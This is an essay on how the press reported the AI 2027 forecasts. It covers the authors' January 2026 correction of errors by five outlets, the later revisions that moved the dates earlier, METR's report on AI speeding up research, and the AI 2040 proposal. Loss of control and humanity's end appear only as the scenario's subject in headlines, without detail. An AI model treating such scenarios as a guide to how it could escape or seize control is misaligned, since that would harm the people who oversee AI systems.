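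In Argentina, a researcher's resignation from Anthropic brought the scenario back into the news in September. The headline of Perfil's *Cómo sería el día en el que la IA nos mate* (2026) is about what the day AI kills us all would be like, according to a scenario of what could happen in 2027. The Spanish verbs are conditional, so Perfil did not claim that it would happen. But the headline puts the killing and the year in one sentence, as Inc. had, when 2027 was less than four months away.

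The Austrian trade magazine Industriemagazin chose a different danger for its headline, loss of control, which the scenario's race ending does place in 2027. Its undated German article is headed *AI 2027*, followed by the German for "the gloomy scenario of the AI labs' loss of control".

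## The authors' correction of 27 January 2026

On 27 January, three weeks after the Guardian's report, the forecasters replied in their AI Futures Project newsletter. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Brendan Halstead, a colleague who had also worked on the December announcement, wrote that recent news articles "make substantial errors in their reporting". They asked people not to assume that the articles accurately described anything they had written or believed.

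The authors began with the views they had not changed since April 2025. They thought that somebody would eventually build AGI and superintelligence, perhaps soon, and that they could not confidently name the year. In a footnote, they admitted that people other than reporters had also found it hard to follow how the forecasts had changed.

### What the authors objected to

They made three complaints. Some outlets had implied that the group was confident an AI milestone would arrive in 2027. Some had compared the group's old most likely year with a date that the new model gives when every input is at its median. And some had presented the default date on the group's website, which came from Lifland's inputs, as Kokotajlo's view. The authors put the names of the outlets in brackets after each complaint:

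| | Implied confidence in 2027 | Compared the old mode with a median-parameter date | Presented Lifland's inputs as Kokotajlo's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Guardian | yes | yes | yes |
| Daily Mirror | yes | yes | yes |
| The Independent | | yes | yes |
| The Washington Post | | yes | yes |
| Inc. | yes | | |

They also accused The Washington Post, and no other outlet, of comparing the old mode with the median in Kokotajlo's November post on X.

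Some copies of the correction list only four articles and leave out the Post's, probably because some of the software that copies web pages dropped a line. The authors almost certainly didn't withdraw the complaint. The Post's headline is in a copy of the AI Futures Project post from 26 February, missing from a copy from 14 March, and back in an August copy as the fourth of five. Even the March copy names the Post in two of the complaints.

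The authors didn't quote any passages from the articles, so anyone who wants to check a complaint has to guess which sentence prompted it. They mentioned extinction only in the headlines they listed, and the milestones they named were the superhuman coder, AGI and superintelligence. This left the most alarming mistake in the coverage uncorrected. Someone who had read the Mirror's headline about the "terrifying end of humanity" would have learned about medians from the correction, but not that the group had never forecast a date for that end. Perhaps the authors thought this too obvious to mention, or didn't want to sound as if they were playing down a danger they take seriously. They explained in a footnote that they had concentrated on timelines because the articles had, which is true of the articles' dates but much less true of their headlines.

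### Seven years or two and a half

People who read The Guardian or The Independent would have come away with two years, 2027 and 2034, and many of them would have subtracted one from the other. The correction gives the dates they needed for a fair comparison:

| Date | Milestone | Kind of date | Whose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | AGI, though both newspapers attached it to automated coding | Most likely year at publication | The authors' |
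| 2034 | Superintelligence | Most probably one run of the model with every input at its median | The model's, with Lifland's inputs |
| 2028, in April 2025 | AGI | Median of his own view | Kokotajlo's |
| December 2030, in January 2026 | AGI | Median of his own view | Kokotajlo's |
| 2031, in April 2025 | AGI | Median of his own view | Lifland's |
| January 2035, in January 2026 | AGI | Median of his own view | Lifland's |

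Nobody forecast 2027 and then replaced it with 2034.

When a forecaster had named only a year, the group used the middle of that year, because it had no more exact record of what he meant. By this method, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from mid-2028 to December 2030, just under two and a half years, and Lifland's moved from mid-2031 to the start of 2035, three and a half years. These figures look more precise than they are. Since "2028" could mean any time from January to December, Kokotajlo's change could be anything from about two years to about three.

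If 2027 and 2034 also stand for the middle of their years, it is possible to work out what the seven-year gap consists of:

| Part of the gap | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| From the most likely year, 2027, to his own median in April 2025 | 1 year | 4 years |
| Change in his own median by January 2026 | about 2½ years | 3½ years |
| From his new median to 2034 | about 3½ years | minus ½ year |
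| Total | 7 years | 7 years |

In Kokotajlo's case, only about a third of the gap comes from a change in his forecast. Half of it comes from comparing his date for AGI with someone else's date for superintelligence.

For Lifland, half of the gap is real, but the last step goes in the opposite direction. The 2034 date came from his inputs, but it wasn't his own forecast for superintelligence either, because his median for AGI, a lower bar, was already 2035.

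A newspaper that reported a substantial delay to AGI, based on Kokotajlo's and Lifland's forecasts, would still have been right. In the just under ten months between the publication of AI 2027 and the correction, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved later by about 29 months, or roughly three months for every month that passed. Lifland's moved later by more than four months for every month that passed.

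Down or Haygarth could have calculated in early January how far Kokotajlo's forecast had moved. The launch post on Astral Codex Ten gave his median for the intelligence explosion as 2028, which the group's history treats as his date for AGI, and his post on X gave "around 2030". Lifland's change would have been much harder to calculate, because the history cites no public statement for his 2031 date.

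Kokotajlo and Lifland had changed their forecasts less for coding, the milestone that The Guardian and The Independent wrote about most. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives their pre-update medians for the automated coder as late 2029 for Kokotajlo and early 2032 for Lifland. Each is one to two years later than the same man's April 2025 median for the superhuman coder, a harder milestone. Kokotajlo's date also fits the copy of the December announcement in which he kept the model's date, not the copy in which he added a year.

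### How far the complaints hold up

The body of the Guardian's article gives little support to the complaint about confidence. Down called the year "most likely" and quoted Kokotajlo's caveat about longer timelines. The Independent did the same, but the authors didn't accuse it of implying confidence. The only apparent reason for the difference is the Guardian's headline and opening sentence, where "delayed" does suggest that the timeline had been fixed.

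The same complaint is far too mild for the Inc. article, in which Sheridan wrote that Kokotajlo had predicted the end of the world for April 2027. That claim goes well beyond "implying that we were confident" in a milestone.

One reader of the correction suggested that the group use probability words more consistently and pointed to the literature on "words of estimative probability", a term from intelligence analysis for phrases such as "likely" and "almost certain". That might help a little, but people hear "most likely" as "likely", even though it was an accurate phrase for the mode. The wording "probably not by the end of 2027, but more likely then than in any other single year" is clumsy, but it would have prevented more confusion than a better adjective.

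The authors had a stronger case against comparing a mode with a median-parameter date, because that mistake produces an apparent delay even when no forecaster has changed his mind. They also took part of the blame, writing that the comparison was "wrong, but tricky" because they hadn't reported their new mode or their old medians "very prominently". Even a reporter who understood the statistics and wanted to compare the old mode with the new one would have struggled to find the new one.

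The correction could have gone further, because the December announcement had encouraged people to think of a large shift. In that post the AI Futures Project wrote that improvements to the model had led to "a roughly 3-5 year shift in our median for full coding automation". "Our median" sounds like the forecasters' own opinion, but the figure is the difference between their two models. The statement is fair as a description of the models, and a journalist who wanted a big number could honestly have reported that the group's model now put the superhuman coder up to five years later.

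Lifland's own median had moved much less than the model's. In April 2025 he had already set his later than the old model's December 2028 to allow for mistakes in the model, so he had less to change when the group later found some.

An earlier wording of the announcement probably also explains why Haygarth reported "about a three-year delay to the process" in The Independent. A podcast listing for *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* preserves a version in which the new model predicts "about 3 years longer timelines to full coding automation" than the old one. Haygarth could have got three years by subtracting one date from another, but the simpler explanation is that he took the number from the authors. If so, the mistake was to apply it to the whole "process" and put 2034 next to it.

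The Independent also had the best defence against the complaint about Lifland's inputs, because it gave 2034 as the result of the group's "new modelling" and reported Kokotajlo's own prediction separately as "around 2030". Haygarth didn't mention Lifland, and by quoting Kokotajlo to explain the revision he made it look as if Kokotajlo shared the model's dates, but he never attributed 2034 to Kokotajlo.

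Sheridan did, in Inc., but the authors left Inc. out of this complaint. They may have had a reason not to accuse Inc. of confusing a mode with a median-parameter date, since Sheridan never called 2027 the most likely year. No similar reason applies to this complaint, so the omission looks like an oversight.

### What the group changed

The authors changed the website's default inputs to Kokotajlo's "to reduce confusion", but noted that the original site had clearly labelled the displayed dates as Lifland's. The new default fits the press coverage better because Kokotajlo is the person reporters write about and he mostly defers to the model.

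The switch doesn't remove the difference between a single run with median inputs and the median of thousands of runs, and the authors didn't mention changing that part of the display.

They also pointed to a paragraph they had "recently added" to the foreword of AI 2027, the November note calling 2027 their most likely year. The note predates the newspaper stories, which helps their case because every reporter who opened the scenario in January could have read it. But it also weakens their complaint about the Guardian, because Down may well have taken the phrase "most likely" from it.

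The December announcement also got two notes directing readers to the correction, one near the top and one beside the comparison of the models. These were probably the most useful changes for later reporters, who were more likely to start from the announcement than from a post about other journalists' mistakes.

### How the outlets responded

Under the forum copy of the correction, a reader who had helped with a similar dispute asked whether the group had contacted the press. In a reply on the AI Futures Project post, someone writing on the group's behalf said it had emailed each publication's contact address. Only one publication, which the writer didn't name, had answered, and it "denied that there was anything wrong in their article".

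A denial from most of the five would not have been absurd. Two of the three complaints begin with the word "implying", and the other is about a comparison. An editor at The Independent could have checked the article sentence by sentence and found that 2027 had been the most likely year, that Kokotajlo had written "around 2030", and that the model had most probably given 2034. Newspapers are used to correcting false statements, but it is much harder to get them to correct true ones that mislead when put together. Inc. could not have defended itself this way, because its opening sentence was false.

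The silence of the other four is weak evidence of what they thought. Another reader advised the group to write directly to the reporters and their editors, since a general contact address is a poor way to reach them. The group had considered sending a second round of emails linking to the correction, but there is no record of whether it did.

On 29 January, two days after the correction, The Independent's article still reported a three-year delay and a 2034 date, with no note about the complaint. No correction by any of the other outlets is known either, though outlets can change articles online without announcing it.

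Even people who read the correction could miss part of it. Longterm Wiki, a reference site that keeps a copy, says the authors objected to a comparison between old modal predictions and "new median predictions". That was their objection to The Washington Post's use of Kokotajlo's post on X. Their broader complaint, against four outlets, was about a run of the model with median inputs.

Voss was still reporting the seven-year version in October 2026, almost nine months after the authors published both of Kokotajlo's medians in their correction.

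## The forecasts that moved earlier again in 2026, and how they were reported

When Voss wrote in October that Kokotajlo had moved his date to 2034, Kokotajlo had already brought his forecasts forward twice, in April and in August. A month later he and his colleagues returned to 2027.

### April: back to the starting point

On 2 April 2026 the AI Futures Project published the first of its planned quarterly revisions, subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" Kokotajlo's median forecast for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Their dates for AGI also moved about a year and a half earlier. Coding agents, AI systems that carry out whole programming jobs, had improved faster over the winter than the forecasters expected.

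| Median for automated coding | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Halstead |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 (superhuman coder) | 2028 | 2030 | no entry |
| January 2026 (automated coder) | late 2029 | early 2032 | no entry |
| April 2026 (automated coder) | mid-2028 | mid-2030 | no entry |
| August 2026 (automated coder) | November 2027 | January 2030 | January 2029 |

Three months after The Guardian reported the delay, both men were again forecasting the years they had given when AI 2027 came out in April 2025. But the new forecasts were for the automated coder, a somewhat easier milestone than the original superhuman coder, so on a strict comparison both men's timelines were probably still a little later than before.

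The two revisions also had different causes. Most of December's shift came from fixing the model, while much of April's came from what AI had done in the meantime. The April revision moved the forecasts earlier, which would have surprised anyone who took the January story as a sign that forecasters had watched AI and lost confidence in it.

### Slower than the scenario, sooner than the forecast

Kokotajlo's remark that things were going "somewhat slower" than the scenario stayed true for most of the year, even as his dates moved earlier. In February, *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the scenario's predictions for 2025 with what had happened. Progress on the quantitative predictions had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and Lifland and Kokotajlo thought most of the other predictions were on schedule.

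If that pace continued, the progression from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029, whereas the scenario fits it into 2027. They expected slower growth in computing power and staff to push these dates later, before accounting for any help from AI. The 65% also depended on grouping the predictions by category before averaging. Counting each prediction separately gave 75%, but they thought the lower figure was the better guide.

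By July the group had more data and raised its estimate of real progress to about 75% of the scenario's pace. In August it gave a range of 70 to 90%. At 75%, events that take twelve months in the story take sixteen in reality. The group said the scenario's biggest error was its forecast of how prominent AI would be in the public's mind, which the group had checked against a survey. AI was also speeding up software research much less than the scenario had forecast, partly because the group now thought it had overestimated the speed-up at the story's starting point. In the scenario, the Chinese government also merges the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but there was no sign of this.

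The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* presented the August forecasts. It described the dates as only slightly earlier than before and mostly explained a new method for calculating them. The method starts from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies, instead of time horizons, whose threshold is uncertain. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so the forecasters track the part above 1 and assume that it doubles at a steady rate.

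Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. The part of the uplift above 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. The full model also lets AI speed up AI research. He arrived at November 2027 after combining this method with two others, one based on time horizons and one on the revenue of the leading AI company.

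Uplift is hard to measure. In an April survey, Anthropic's employees put theirs at about 4 on average, up from 1.25 seven months earlier. A METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. Kokotajlo's 2 is a judgement between the two. His choice affects the date less than one might expect because the growth is exponential. With his other two numbers unchanged, a starting uplift of 1.2 gives May 2029 and a starting uplift of 4 gives September 2027.

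He was struck that all three methods gave him similar dates, which made him a little more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, since he chose the inputs for each method, and the group conceded that its members might have unconsciously steered towards what they already believed. The three forecasters also disagreed with one another. Kokotajlo gave a 10% chance that the automated coder would arrive after April 2030, while Lifland gave the same chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

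From August, the group's forecasts give the dates on which AI would reach each milestone if development went as fast as is technically feasible. Earlier forecasts were vague about whether they allowed for governments or companies slowing development.

### November: 2027 after all

On 5 November METR published an investigation into how fast Anthropic was improving its models. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report whose title means "Former OpenAI researcher changes his tune", METR spent eleven weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff. METR found that since October 2025 the models' combined score on a set of tests had been rising by about 29 points a year instead of 15, or about 1.9 times as fast as before. That estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times under different assumptions about the difficulty of the tests.

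METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current extra speed, or roughly 0.7 of the extra 0.9. AI's help alone would therefore make progress about 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. When the AI Futures Project reproduced the scenario's trends in its model, AI's help did not reach that level until about April 2027. Reality was now about five months ahead of the scenario on this measure, although in August the forecasters had found it well behind on a closely related one, AI's speed-up of software research.

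The group responded within a week with *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), subtitled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". All the authors now thought a superhuman AI researcher was likely to arrive in 2027, assuming nobody substantially and deliberately slowed development. This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human team without AI. The group also gave a 35 to 65% chance that TED-AI, their measure of AGI, would arrive before 2028.

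This was a modest step for Kokotajlo, who in August had given even odds of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029, but a much larger one for Lifland. Lifland's August median for the automated coder, an easier milestone, was January 2030, so he had moved by more than two years in less than three months. By comparison, his median for AGI slipped by three and a half years between April 2025 and January 2026.

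Several rough calculations gave similar dates. Extrapolating the recent improvement in AI's research taste gave July or September 2027, a month before or after the August 2027 date in the original scenario. A calculation based on employees' reports of how much AI helped them gave mid-2028. The earliest date, February 2027, came from the simulations in the group's existing model that matched METR's estimate.

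That last method is the least convincing. In August even Kokotajlo's version of the model, the fastest of the three, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The filter therefore discards nearly everything the model had predicted and relies on the rest. Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that the model had been wrong, and they had only tentative ideas about why.

Anthropic had the right to remove confidential material from the public version of METR's report, and METR wrote that this version lacked most of the evidence it had found most useful for its main conclusions. Outsiders can see a curve that supports the 1.9 but have much less evidence to check the 80%, and the comparison with the scenario depends on both figures.

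Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objected to the claim that automating AI research would quickly produce an AI as good as top experts at everything else. Tadepalli had written an explainer that largely endorsed METR's findings, but pointed out that they concern the automation of AI research. People who expect AGI to take decades often accept that this automation may come soon. They doubt that expertise in other fields would quickly follow, because the AI would need data from those fields that may be slow to collect. METR's report contains no evidence on that point, so it gives them little reason to change their minds.

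Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thought the forecasters had moved in the right direction but too far. He gave a somewhat less than 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. He was also puzzled that people had needed to hear from METR what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their own pace, and he thought many should have changed their forecasts months earlier. That seems a fair criticism of a group whose dates moved so far in response to one report, although it is reasonable to wait for outside evidence before believing a company's claims about its own success.

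### AI 2040 is a plan

The group published *AI 2040* between the April and August revisions. A reader of the January headlines could easily mistake it for another postponement, because the dates in the titles go from 2027 to 2040 and 2034 falls between them.

The year in the new title is a target. Axios, which had the first look at the essay in July, reported that it called for delaying superintelligence until 2040. The six authors wanted to slow research down, force AI companies to be more open and spread power among more companies and countries. Larsen told Axios that the dangerous part of development should take "many, many years, maybe a decade or so", instead of one year. Kokotajlo argued that the extra time would let society prepare and solve more of the problems.

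In January, reporters used "delay" to mean a change in what forecasters expected, but in July it meant something governments and companies would have to do deliberately. The two kinds of date are compatible, as the August assumption shows, because the forecasts describe what happens if nobody holds AI back, while *AI 2040* describes what the authors would like people to do about it. In November, when the forecast was at its shortest, the authors called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement, and referred readers to *AI 2040* for the agreement.

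Axios got this right. Its headline, about a warning that "calls for slowing race to superintelligence", gave no year that readers could mistake for a prediction. But Axios described AI 2027 as a report "predicting dire outcomes", which leaves out the hopeful ending, and didn't mention that in April the group had moved its forecasts to earlier dates.

### Who reported the earlier dates

Some small websites covered the April revision. *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026), published on a site about AI tools, gave the old and new dates for both Kokotajlo and Lifland and explained which milestone the dates referred to. None of the January newspaper stories did all of this, though its writer had an easier job because the group now put each man's median next to his name.

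A second article, Smith's *AI-2027 Authors Accelerate AGI Timelines, Citing Rapid Progress in Agentic Coding*, was labelled as AI-generated. It correctly reported that the forecast for automating software engineering had moved about a year and a half earlier. But it called the milestone "Daniel's Automated Coder (AC) median", which mixes up the forecaster, the event and the statistic. The press had mixed up the same three things in January, though less visibly.

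Two searches for a later Guardian story about the revised dates and one for a story in The Independent found nothing, but three searches are too few to show that neither paper ran one. No search covered Inc. or The Washington Post, so it is unknown whether either reported the revised dates.

The old dates still appeared in the press after the April revision. Voss quoted test results for a model from September 2026 but still gave the early 2030s as Kokotajlo's date for autonomous coding, although Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder had been November 2027 since August. Voss also wrote that Kokotajlo "isn't alone in that reassessment", but Kokotajlo had already reversed it.

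The November forecast spread more widely. The Chinese report came out two days after it, and its text is more careful than most of the English coverage in January. It distinguishes METR's measurement from METR's guess, explains what a superhuman AI researcher would have to do, and gives three methods with three different dates. But according to its one-line summary, the forecast moved five months earlier. Five months was how far AI's estimated contribution was ahead of the scenario. The forecasts themselves had moved by much more, at least in Lifland's case. As with The Guardian, people who read only the top of the article would have seen a claim that the rest of it did not support.

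On 19 November the American defence news site Defense One published *‘I was seriously wrong’* (Croxton, 2026). The rest of the headline said that experts thought superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". It attributes this view to "experts" in general, not to Kokotajlo. The words "may" and "as soon as" suit a forecast with roughly even odds.

Specialists were sometimes less careful. Tadepalli reported the 35 to 65% chance of TED-AI accurately, but then wrote in summary that the group predicted superintelligence in 2027. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel did something similar when he introduced a debate between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher who expects full automation around 2040. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) wrote that Kokotajlo thought an intelligence explosion before 2029 was more than 50% likely, while Erdil put it at about 20%. A few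 paragraphs later he wrote, "Daniel, of course, expects superintelligence next year." Kokotajlo may well expect that, but a probability of about a half had been reported as a prediction for 2027, as had happened in 2025. If 2028 arrives without superintelligence, people will probably quote the prediction without the probability.

### A reader who stopped in January

By November 2026, Kokotajlo's forecast was closer to the original AI 2027 scenario than it had been when he published it. In April 2025 he had given about a 40% chance of AGI by the end of 2027, while most of his colleagues expected a longer wait. By November, even the lowest estimate among the authors was 35%. Someone who saw only the January headlines would have ended the year believing that the best-known pessimist about AI had been too early and had pushed his forecast back.

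This reader would also have been wrong about how much time the forecasters thought was left. The Guardian and The Independent had given 2034 for superintelligence, and The Washington Post had written in its headline that the world had "a few more years". People make plans based on such reports, or more often put off making them. A 2034 date suggests that a government could spend several years considering what to do about AI. The November authors thought the companies might automate their own research within fourteen months and were not on track to make such a system safe.

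The November milestones, like the December ones, are about what AI can do. But a reader who had learned from the January headlines that doomsday had moved from 2027 to 2034 would naturally conclude, on hearing that the forecast had returned to 2027, that doomsday had moved back too. Mowshowitz separates the time until AI reaches a given ability from the time until people can no longer change course, until AI is visibly in charge, and until everyone is dead.
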